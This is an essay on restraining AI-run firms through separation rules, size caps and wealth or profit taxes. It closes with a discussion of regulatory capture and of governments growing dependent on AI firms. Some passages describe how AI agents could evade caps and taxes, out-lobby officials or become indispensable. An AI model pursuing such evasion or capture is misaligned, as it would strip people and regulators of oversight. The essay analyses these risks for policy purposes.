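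The long struggle weakens the claim that bright-line rules save time. They do so mainly when legislators set them before firms have grown past the limits. Almost no AI-run firms exist yet, so legislators could adopt a separation rule now with little disruption, though they would have to guess which combinations of businesses will turn out to be dangerous.

Some railways owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over that of other shippers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 therefore forbade railways to carry goods they had produced or had an interest in, except timber. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that merely holding shares in a genuinely separate coal company did not count as an interest in its coal. Later rulings stopped railways from running such companies as their own departments, but the clause lost much of its force long before Congress repealed it in 1995. How the law defined an interest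 mattered as much as the ban itself. An AI-run firm could try the same thing by moving a forbidden business into a company with separate books and the same owner.

The separations each lasted more than 60 years on paper. They restrained organic growth, since a railway could not simply open a mine and carry its coal to market, but none limited how large a firm could grow within its permitted business.

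### What to measure

Most of the precedents used measures of size that suited banks, railways or utilities. A size cap for AI-run firms would need a measure that rises with a firm's share of the economy's resources and is hard for the firm to manipulate.

Assets are the obvious measure of size, but the result can depend heavily on how they are counted. Section 622 generally counts a bank's assets weighted by risk, minus its capital. A bank with $1 trillion in ordinary business loans and $100 billion in capital would count as $900 billion. If it swapped half of the loans for US government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero, it would count as $400 billion, though it would be just as big. Weighting by risk makes sense in a rule about bank failures but not in one about concentration. Counting assets at their full value would solve this problem, but an AI-run firm may own very little. It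 can lease its shops and rent computing power by the hour, and accounting rules usually leave out the value of customer data and instructions that a firm develops for itself.

Revenue is harder to hide but easy to reclassify. An AI-run retailer that buys and resells $300 million of goods a year could instead let its suppliers sell directly to customers and take a 15% commission. It could then report revenue of $45 million, far below a $200 million threshold, even though the same agents would control the same trade. Revenue also exaggerates the size of firms with thin margins. Walmart's worldwide sales equal roughly 2% of America's gross domestic product (GDP), but about three-quarters of that money pays for the goods it sells.

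Value added, a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, might be a better measure than revenue. The total across the economy roughly equals GDP, so a firm's value added can be compared with GDP to estimate its share of output. By this measure Walmart's share is below 0.6%. A firm that switched from reselling goods to charging commissions would barely change its value added, and governments with a value-added tax already collect much of the data. But value added measures income, not wealth, so it would miss a firm's accumulation of land or shares.

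Computing power appeals to legislators as a basis for limits because advanced AI depends on it. The Sanders bill's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to training a model, so it would not apply to an AI-run firm that rents its model. A limit on the computing power a firm uses to run its agents would be more relevant, but it would weaken as software became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given task halved every year, a fixed limit would allow eight times as much work after three years. The bill would have the Treasury adjust its training threshold annually for this reason, which again leaves an official to decide the limit. A firm's use of computing power also bears little relation to its wealth. An agent that decides once a month how to invest $10 billion may use less than a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

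The number of agents is the weakest measure, because the firm decides what counts as one. It could merge ten agents into one that does their jobs in turn, or give a single agent more powerful tools. The dispute over thick identity showed that even someone who can see every running copy may not know how many distinct agents there are.

A law could combine several measures of size and apply to any firm that exceeded the limit on any one of them. That would block the simplest ways to evade it but cover more harmless firms. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, already objects that the Sanders bill's $200 million threshold probably covers more than the leading companies.

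The measure of size needs to be more precise for a cap than for a law that only triggers duties, because a company wrongly placed under a cap has to stop growing, while one wrongly given duties bears some extra cost. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would use size to trigger duties. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue and generally cover models developed with at least $100 million in computing resources. These companies would have to report serious incidents and be able to shut down their most advanced models. The EU's Digital Markets Act also uses size thresholds to trigger duties.

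### Lost economies of scale and foreign rivals

The main objection to caps is that large firms often offer better products at lower prices. Slawson cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about $100 million training GPT-4, and running a model costs little by comparison. A developer with 10 million customers could recover that by charging each one $10, but a developer capped at 1 million customers would have to charge $100. Slawson's figures are several years old, and developers now spend far more on training, which strengthens the objection. But he also expected falling computing costs and diminishing returns to scale to help smaller developers catch up.

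This objection applies more strongly to AI developers than to AI-run firms. Ten retailers can rent one model and share its training cost, so capping the retailers' size would not duplicate that cost. They would still lose some economies of scale in warehouses, purchasing and data. A cap also limits the firms that customers like best, and those customers would have to go elsewhere.

Corrigan (2025) gives the main reply in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, arguing that dominance can slow progress. He cites the telephone company AT&T, whose research arm, Bell Labs, helped create the semiconductor, but which held back some inventions, including the answering machine, for fear of harming its existing business. A 1956 settlement with the government barred AT&T from industries outside telecommunications and made it license its more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists later found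 that this raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%, much of it by small and medium-sized companies.

The settlement kept AT&T out of neighbouring markets, which makes it a good precedent for separation. It is a weaker precedent for size caps, because AT&T remained a huge telephone monopoly. The free licences may also account for most of the gain. Corrigan acknowledges that AT&T's monopoly profits helped pay for Bell Labs, and cites research suggesting that innovation rises with competition but falls when competition becomes too intense.

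Supporters of large firms add that foreign companies would take the business that domestic firms had to give up. The Financial Stability Oversight Council had a similar worry about section 622, which counts an American bank's worldwide liabilities but only those of a foreign bank's US operations. It warned that this difference could leave more of the largest firms in the American market under foreign ownership.

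Corrigan accepts that large companies compete more effectively abroad but argues that an industry of a few similar giants is fragile because they share the same blind spots. He thinks a more varied American industry might have produced its own DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models rivalled those of the American leaders. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that DeepSeek used a fraction of the leaders' resources. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a smaller company can catch up with larger ones at a given moment, but weaker evidence that a country could cap its leaders without losing ground. Nobody had capped the American leaders, and DeepSeek could learn from what they had already built.

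The drawbacks of a size cap depend heavily on where legislators set it. A limit of 1% of GDP, in value added, would bind few if any human-run companies today, so customers would lose little of the benefit they now get from scale. But it would not restrain a fast-growing AI-run firm until late. At d = 0.5, a firm that started with 0.1% of the economy would take about 4.6 years to reach the limit. A much lower limit would act sooner, but it would force the break-up of ordinary supermarkets and car makers unless it applied only to AI-run firms. In that case, human-run firms could outgrow AI-run firms whether or not they served customers better.

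## The view that taxes should slow the growth of AI-held wealth

Supporters of taxation would have the government take part of the profit or wealth that a firm could otherwise reinvest, without limiting the firm's size. The government could share the money with people who own no part of the firm. Stopping a very profitable firm from outgrowing the economy would require far higher tax rates than governments charge today.

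### How a tax acts on compounding

Let r be the return a holder earns on its wealth before tax, t the rate of income tax, w a yearly tax on the wealth itself, and c the share of wealth that the holder pays out or spends each year. Its wealth then grows at the rate

r(1 − t) − w − c

The holder's share of the economy falls only if its wealth grows more slowly after tax than the economy does. Suppose the holder earns a 30% annual return before tax and pays nothing out, while the rest of the economy grows by 5% a year. An income tax alone would have to exceed about 83% to reduce the holder's share, leaving it less than a sixth of its return. With a 25% income tax, the holder's after-tax return is 22.5%, so the wealth tax would have to exceed 17.5%.

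| Taxes | Yearly growth after tax | Years from a 0.1% share to half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32 |
| 25% income tax | 22.5% | 45 |
| 25% income tax, 2% wealth tax | 20.5% | 50 |
| 80% income tax | 6% | about 730 |
| 25% income tax, 17.5% wealth tax | 5% | never |

The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed a yearly minimum tax of 2% on fortunes of at least €100 million, a plan that French politicians fiercely debated, according to Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman*. In this example, a 2% rate would cause a delay of about five years.

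Large companies also pay less than the official rate. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American advocacy group, calculated that Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla paid 4.9% of their 2025 profits in US federal income tax, compared with the official rate of 21%. At 4.9%, the holder in the example would reach half the economy in 34 years, only two years later than with no tax.

A wealth tax rate that rises with the holder's size works like a soft ceiling. Suppose the rate is ten times the holder's share of the economy, so that a holder with 0.1% pays 1% and a holder with 1% pays 10%. With a 30% return and a 25% income tax, the share stops rising at 1.75%, where the wealth tax reaches 17.5%. At a 50% return, it stops at 3.25%. More profitable firms can therefore grow larger, which a fixed size cap would not allow. If legislators wrote the brackets in dollars instead, they would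 have to raise them regularly to keep the ceiling from falling as a share of the economy.

### Taxing profits to limit corporate power

America's corporate income tax began partly as a restraint on big business. *A New Corporate Tax* (Avi-Yonah, 2021) recounts that Congress adopted it in 1909, at a rate of 1%, while the government was suing Standard Oil and other trusts and was not very confident of winning. President Taft valued the information it would give officials about companies' real profits. The law also made tax returns public so voters could see which companies earned the most, but Congress dropped that provision a year later.

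Avi-Yonah, a law professor, wants to restore the original purpose of the corporate tax. He would exempt the normal return on an investment, which is the least that investors need to make it worthwhile, and tax anything above that, which economists call rents. Taxing rents should not deter investors, because they would have invested for less. The rate would rise to 80% on profits above $10 billion a year. If companies split up to escape the top rate, he would count that as a success. To stop them from splitting only on paper, he would add together the profits of companies under at least 50% common ownership. This test also matters when many AI agents may count as one firm.

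Even an 80% tax rate is just below the 83% in the example, so a firm earning a 30% return would still grow slightly faster than the economy. If a firm earning 20% paid 21% on its first $10 billion of profits and 80% on the rest, it would stop outgrowing the economy once its profits reached about $118 billion.

That calculation assumes that the firm pays tax on the profits it reinvests, but under Avi-Yonah's plan it often would not. He exempts normal returns by letting companies deduct the full cost of buildings and equipment in the year they buy them. An AI-run firm that spent all its profit on warehouses and robots would report no taxable profit and keep growing at 30%. He would spread the deduction for research over 15 years, so a firm that put its profits into better software would pay more. His tax would therefore work well on a monopolist that pays out its profits but poorly on the firm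 in the selection argument, which reinvests everything. Removing the deduction would fix this, but normal returns would then be taxed too.

Existing taxes seem to favour large companies. Hager and Baines (2023), in *Does the US Tax Code Encourage Market Concentration*, found that since the mid-1980s the top 10% of listed American corporations have consistently had a larger share of total profits after tax than before it. A graduated corporate tax rate could reverse that advantage even if it didn't stop any company from growing. Equitable Growth's *Combating market power through a graduated U.S. corporate income tax* describes such a tax as a "constant nudge" towards competition.

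### Taxing capital once labour no longer matters

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why the rich have not already come to own nearly everything by saving. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. If robots and AI could do all the work, additional capital would remain useful and its return would no longer fall. Nearly everything would then belong to whoever was richest at the start and saved the most. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with rates that rise steeply with wealth, would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

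They write about human fortunes, but an AI-run firm that pays nothing out saves at the highest possible rate. Inheritance tax, which they favour because people care less about their heirs' money than their own, would affect such a firm only when an owner died. They also suggest a minimum spending rate, which would raise c in the formula. American foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but a 5% requirement would hardly matter if returns were many times higher.

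Trammell and Patel's case depends on full automation. A fast-growing firm's return will fall even without a tax as long as human workers, building sites or customers remain scarce. They also concede that a capital tax would do more damage in an automated economy than today, because growth would come from saving, which the tax discourages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what tax would leave people best off. While humans still consume most of what the economy makes, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes and largely spare the normal return on capital. Consumption taxes fail later, if autonomous AI systems come to own the capital and spend much of the output on their own goals. For that stage they model a single AI that owns everything. Each year it spends a fixed fraction on its goals, the government takes a fraction τ of the remainder for people,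 and the AI reinvests what is left:

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × G × this year's capital

G is the factor by which the capital would grow each year without the tax. The best tax rate, τ, is 1 − β, where β measures how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. A common estimate for β is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4%. If G is 1.2, the AI's capital then grows by 15.2% a year instead of 20%. If people are less willing to wait when they expect to be richer later, the best tax rises to about 11% and growth falls to about 7%.

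In both cases the AI's wealth keeps growing, because next year's revenue depends on it. Korinek and Lockwood analyse taxes as a source of revenue and leave aside any danger in letting an AI own so much. Their model also assumes that the government can always collect. Anyone worried about AI control would therefore want a much higher rate than theirs. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

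Other proposals would tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and produce. *Position* (2026) recommends token taxes to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages, and sets aside an economy dominated by autonomous AI as an extreme forecast. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final consumers' tokens, so as not to discourage businesses from using AI. Either tax would have the same weakness as a cap on computing power, because token use is also a poor guide to a firm's wealth.

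### Paying in shares

Some AI companies and their leaders have proposed giving the public a stake in their growth. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested that companies above a certain value should give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a national fund that would pay every adult citizen. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. The Sanders bill would also collect its tax in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a similar plan by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for an equity tax on generative AI firms. Korinek and Lockwood favor such funds as a form of insurance, since the funds would pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy.

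A company that pays the tax by issuing new shares keeps all its cash, so the tax changes who owns the company but does not slow its growth. At 2.5% a year, the original owners would own half of the company after about 27 years. This would do much to spread AI-held wealth among people, but it would not limit the share of resources under AI management unless the fund used its votes to demand dividends. A government whose citizens lived on those dividends would also have a reason to protect the firm that paid them.

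### Who the taxpayer is

An AI agent cannot own property, so it cannot owe tax. A tax can fall on the company the agent runs or on the company's shareholders, with different results.

Suppose a woman owns an AI-run firm worth $1 billion and owes $175 million under a 17.5% wealth tax. If the firm pays her a dividend to cover the tax, it grows more slowly. If she instead sells shares to a pension fund, the firm keeps its money and continues to grow by 22.5% a year, though her own fortune only keeps pace with the economy. A personal wealth tax can therefore stop human wealth from concentrating while the AI-run firm still outgrows the economy, so a government that wants to slow the firm reliably has to tax the firm itself.

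Korinek and Lockwood observe that the corporate income tax already applies to legal entities that are not human. A-corps would raise a new difficulty. Arbel and colleagues imagine that an owner might pay a successful AI manager a "salary", meaning permission to spend some of the company's assets on the AI's own goals. If the company could deduct this as a wage, it would pay less tax, and no person would owe tax on the money instead. Lawmakers could prevent this by refusing the deduction.

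### Would taxes discourage an AI?

Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxes may distort the behaviour of AIs less than that of humans, because AIs may have no clear sense of leisure. A surgeon who keeps only half of her extra earnings may choose to work less. An agent told to maximise profit has no leisure to choose instead, and a plan that earns $10 million is still better than one that earns $8 million after the government takes half of each.

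This is a good argument about effort, but it does not cover the decision to invest. The human owner still chooses whether to put money into the firm, and a tax makes that less attractive however hard the agent works. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the tax slows the growth of the AI's capital but does not change the fraction that the AI spends on its own goals. That fraction stays the same because of the preferences they assume.

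Higher tax rates also increase the reward for avoiding tax. Hiding $1 million of profit saves $250,000 at a rate of 25% and $830,000 at 83%. If an AI agent has no interest in leisure, it is easier to tax, but it might also be better at escaping tax. Unlike a human tax adviser, the agent and a thousand copies of it could search for loopholes without rest.

### Valuation and lost investment

To tax wealth, officials must first value it. They can use share prices for listed companies, but Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because outsiders find it hard to value technology. An AI-run firm whose main assets are software and customer records would be hard to value. Its owner might also lack cash to pay the tax. Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* gives the example of Patrick Collison, who holds much of his fortune in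 shares of the payments company Stripe and cannot easily sell them. Paying in shares avoids both problems, although officials would still need a value to decide which firms were large enough to pay.

High tax rates can deter investment even when they seem to fall only on rents. Suppose a $1 million venture has a one-in-five chance of returning $10 million and otherwise returns nothing. Its average payout is $2 million, double the investment. If the government takes 83% of the $9 million gain and gives nothing back for failures, the average payout falls to about $0.5 million, less than the investment, and nobody invests. Much of the winner's apparent rent was compensation for risk. Korinek and Lockwood accept that rent is hard to distinguish from such compensation. A threshold like Avi-Yonah's $10 billion would spare small ventures, unless the prospect of the top rate lowered what buyers would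 pay for them.

The US Constitution may be another obstacle. According to ITEP, four Supreme Court justices have indicated they might strike down a tax on billionaires' unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of assets they have not sold. In 1909 Congress worked around a similar obstacle by calling the corporate tax a charge for the privilege of doing business as a corporation. It might try the same with A-corps by charging a yearly fee that rises with size.

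### Past wealth taxes and holders who move

Most European countries that had wealth taxes have dropped them. The OECD's *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD* (2018) counted twelve member countries with one in 1990 and four in 2017. Germany stopped collecting its tax after its constitutional court ruled in 1995 that it was unfair to value land by outdated assessments but other assets at market prices. Top rates were usually a few per cent at most, so these taxes are little guide to how people would respond to a rate of 17.5%.

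Even low wealth tax rates had large effects on how much wealth people declared. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) studied Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate. A cut of one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43% after six years. About a quarter of the rise came from taxpayers moving and about a fifth from higher house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, which suggests that people had been hiding wealth. Swiss banks did not report customers' balances to the tax authorities, so a country with automatic reporting should have less hidden wealth.

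Faster growth would make capital more mobile. In an example by Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal capital in two countries and sends all new investment to whichever taxes less. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, this takes one year, and at the 30% used above, about a year and a half. They therefore think the tax would need strong international coordination. The global minimum tax on large companies is an early and limited example of such coordination.

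In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 52% voted against it, and voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets unless voters reverse it. On the same day, Californians extended a higher income tax on top earners, and voters in Washington state kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. Taxes on high incomes evidently have more support than taxes on wealth. Proposition 40 would also have done little to slow compounding, since a holder whose wealth grew by 22.5% a year in an economy growing by 5% would have regained its previous share of the economy in about four months.

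Some billionaires left before the vote. The tax would have applied to anyone resident in California on 1 January 2026, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada shortly before that date. CBS News cited a Stanford study that found departures had removed about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, and that the tax might raise only $30 billion of the $100 billion its supporters promised. According to HeadTopics' *California billionaires tax fails*, a reposted news report, the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions, and the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax if wealthy residents left. Economists who backed the measure, including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, noted that venture investment in California had risen since it was announced. Owners could leave the state without moving their companies,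 which is another reason to tax the firm rather than the person.

Opponents of Proposition 40 spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as its supporters (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The opponents' spending was about 1% of what the tax would have raised, even on the Stanford estimate.

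## The view that AI-run firms would capture or outlast their regulators

Sceptics expect AI-run firms to fight any restraint as hard as the opponents of California's wealth tax did, with far more money. Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The sceptics think that AI-run firms rich enough to need restraining would capture their regulators, or become so useful that no government would dare to stop them. Their reasoning has five steps:

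1. Governments restrain firms on the public's behalf partly because they need the public as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters.
2. As AI does more of the work, and the firms that use it pay more of the tax, governments have less need of the public and less reason to protect it.
3. Those firms gain the money and knowledge to shape the rules.
4. Governments come to rely on the same firms for defence, administration and revenue, and cannot afford to stop them.
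5. Legislators therefore weaken or repeal any restraint strong enough to matter.

### Why governments need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make most of this case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep governments and markets working in their favour partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because governments and markets depend on them to function. A government that lets its schools decay ends up with less to tax, and soldiers ordered to fire on their neighbours may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

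AI could remove that pressure without anyone planning it. A company hands decisions to AI agents because its competitors do, and a government automates its army because its rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI ownership and progressive taxes on AI revenue mostly as stopgaps. The more such measures cost, the more companies and countries gain by evading them.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource instead of taxing its citizens. Such a state earns little from educating its people, so it has less reason to educate them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI will not run out and could also replace the people who run the oilfields, the army and the ministries.

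Drago and Laine's own evidence on resource-rich countries is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, whose ruler kept the money within a small circle, still had an infant death rate of 109. Norway saved its oil money in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its taxpayers, if they are already in place.

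Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Few of them work or serve in the army, yet democratic governments rarely cut their pensions, because they vote. A sceptic can answer that today's workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw one themselves. Still, the example shows that a group can keep its political power after it stops producing much.

The argument also depends on how capable AI becomes. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If agents remain unable to do a large part of human work, governments will still need workers. Drago and Laine would see a shift towards the revenue pattern of oil states, with AI in place of oil, as a sign that the curse had begun. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies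 about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This happens, he argued, because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread thinly. Limits on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each, too little for most people to organise over. The limits were worth as much as $2.5 billion in cash to the oil industry.

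Stigler also argued that an industry would prefer a quota or a licence, which can keep newcomers out, to a cash subsidy, which attracts newcomers who want a share. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

On this reasoning, the largest AI-run firms might welcome some of the rules meant to restrain them. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which a rule can make the public safer and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe, and large companies can afford this much more easily than small ones. A licence for AI agents could have the same effect, which is one reason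 the FTC's chairman distrusted the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, think Stigler exaggerated. Business often loses, as it did over many environmental and consumer laws in the 1970s. Congress also deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, so even a thoroughly captured regulator did not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public opinion, but in 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion, and smoking has fallen steeply. The industry's influence delayed restraint by decades but did not prevent it. A delay that long would matter more with a firm that gained on the economy at d = 0.5.

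AI money entered American elections on a large scale in 2026, through two networks with opposite aims:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules in place of differing state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
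| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats and several of its riskier picks lost. In South Carolina it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost a normally safe seat.

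The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million to stop him from reaching Congress. An Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, 35% to 39%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which cites CNBC. The side that spent less won, so this race is poor evidence that money decides elections. But other state legislators may have concluded from it that writing an AI law can lead groups to spend millions of dollars against them.

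Public hostility to AI also limited the influence of this money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis in which The Intercept found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept concluded that the industry had pulled back once it saw how voters felt. Two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House.

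Neither network came close to the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the same elections. A very large AI-run firm could spend far more. If it produced 1% of America's output, its value added would be about $300 billion a year. The whole 2024 federal election, for Congress and the presidency together, cost about $16 billion, or about 5% of that. Campaigns would run out of television time to buy, and voters would tire of the advertising, well before the firm spent that much, but it could also pay for think tanks, newspapers and lawyers.

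Even so, legislators have overruled the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies and investors wanted such a ban. California's experience is more ambiguous. In 2024 the governor vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and which Anthropic endorsed. This fits Stigler's theory, since the bill with an industry backer became law. But the governor had also asked a group of academics for advice between the two bills, and SB 53 drew heavily on their report.

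### Superior expertise

Regulatory capture need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes officials who know that they do not understand a technology, look for people who do, and find them mostly at the dominant companies. Officials who hear the same well-informed account of a problem every week will tend to believe it.

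Regulators are already at a large disadvantage in hiring AI experts, since the standard US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. An AI-run firm would also be harder to investigate. If a regulator suspected that a retailer's AI agents were choosing suppliers in a way that excluded rivals, and no human had made those choices, there would be no manager to question. The regulator would have to read millions of log entries, probably with an AI model's help, and if the retailer also supplied that model, the regulator would be relying on the firm it was investigating to interpret the evidence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a similar dependence among politicians, who formally decide everything but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

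The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves much of the checking to the companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Sceptics can fairly say that the companies offered promises when Congress might have imposed duties. But the Accord did not replace enforcement. The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. New York's and California's laws on large developers also remain binding.

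Regulators can build their own expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute employs technical staff who test leading models, sometimes before release, and publishes what it finds. Its weakness is that it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. A regulator can also rent capable models and use them to read firms' logs. It would be at a disadvantage mainly against a developer that kept its best model for itself.

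Other industries will bring their own experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens. Stigler's main statistical test concerned a similar conflict, between railways and lorries. In the 1930s, American states limited the weight of lorries, and the limits tended to be stricter where railways made shorter journeys and so competed with lorries more directly. Texas and Louisiana limited lorries serving two or more railway stations to 7,000 pounds, and those serving only one to 14,000 pounds.

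Human-run firms might similarly use the law to hold back AI-run ones. But what happened later in road haulage supports the sceptics, because the rules that had once hindered the industry came to protect it. Lorries carried about 4% of freight between cities in 1930 and about a fifth by 1970. By then the number of federally licensed haulage companies had been falling for decades while their traffic grew, because the regulator turned away newcomers.

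### When a government cannot afford to stop a supplier

A government may be unable to act against a firm even when it understands the firm well. Suppose an AI-run firm handles payroll and benefits for much of the country and is doing $10 billion of harm in another part of its business. If closing it would cause $50 billion of disruption, the government will not close it, and the firm knows this. If a rival could take over most of the work within weeks, the disruption might cost only $2 billion, and the threat of closure would become believable. A country's dependence on a firm therefore comes more from a lack of substitutes than from the firm's size. This dependence protects the firm less against fines, which don't interrupt its services unless they bankrupt it.

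The clearest recent case is the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

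The government was willing to punish a major supplier, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. But the order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which suggests the military had quickly come to rely on it. The dispute also complicates the idea that a strong government protects the public from firms, because the company was defending a limit on surveillance that the government wanted removed. Kulveit and colleagues likewise fear that a state may restrain companies for its own purposes once it needs its citizens less.

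Tax revenue creates a slower kind of dependence. A government that taxed AI-run firms heavily and paid the money out to citizens would need those firms to keep earning. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, where people who had lost their economic power would depend on the state to protect them, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. A 17.5% wealth tax might hold a firm's share of the economy steady and still leave the government afraid of losing the firm's tax payments.

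Bailouts of AI firms are possible, but none has happened so far. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for its data centres, then withdrew the remark after an outcry, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout. According to HR NEWS, progressives in the House introduced a resolution in October 2026 opposing any rescue if AI investment collapses. It is easy to oppose bailouts before a crisis, when nobody yet needs an exception like the one that let JPMorgan buy First Republic.

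### Does the argument need AI-run firms?

Much of this argument describes companies that humans run. Stigler's explanation of airline licensing concerned human-run companies, and the tobacco companies hired human lobbyists. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work by Leggett, who treats the corporation as a machine for pursuing returns to capital, with some of the legal rights of people but without their conscience. Governments could also stop depending on workers without AI-run firms, because a company with a human chief executive and ten thousand agents would employ as few people as one with an AI in charge.

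Human staff have been an important check on companies. In the 1990s a former executive, Jeffrey Wigand, and a legal clerk who copied thousands of documents did much to expose what the tobacco companies knew. An AI-run firm would have few employees who could do the same. It might keep more complete records, which a court could demand, but someone would first have to suspect wrongdoing.

Agents could also be more patient than people. American banks needed more than sixty years, and several generations of executives and lobbyists, to get Glass-Steagall repealed. An agent with a stable goal and a good memory could press the same point at every consultation, in every state, while ministers and officials came and went. Using agents would also remove much of the cost of lobbying, which Stigler counted among the limits on capture.

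Cheap lobbying would also help consumers. In Stigler's oil example, consumers lost $25 each because following oil policy was not worth their time. If an agent could read every proposed rule and object on its user's behalf for a few cents, that barrier would shrink. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates of this kind. The result would depend on whether officials could still distinguish real objections from mass-produced copies.

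### Whether the vote is enough

Arbel and colleagues answer the sceptics by arguing that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could ban AIs from critical sectors, tie a firm's size to its record, or require developers to train models in varied ways so that most agents do not end up with the same goals.

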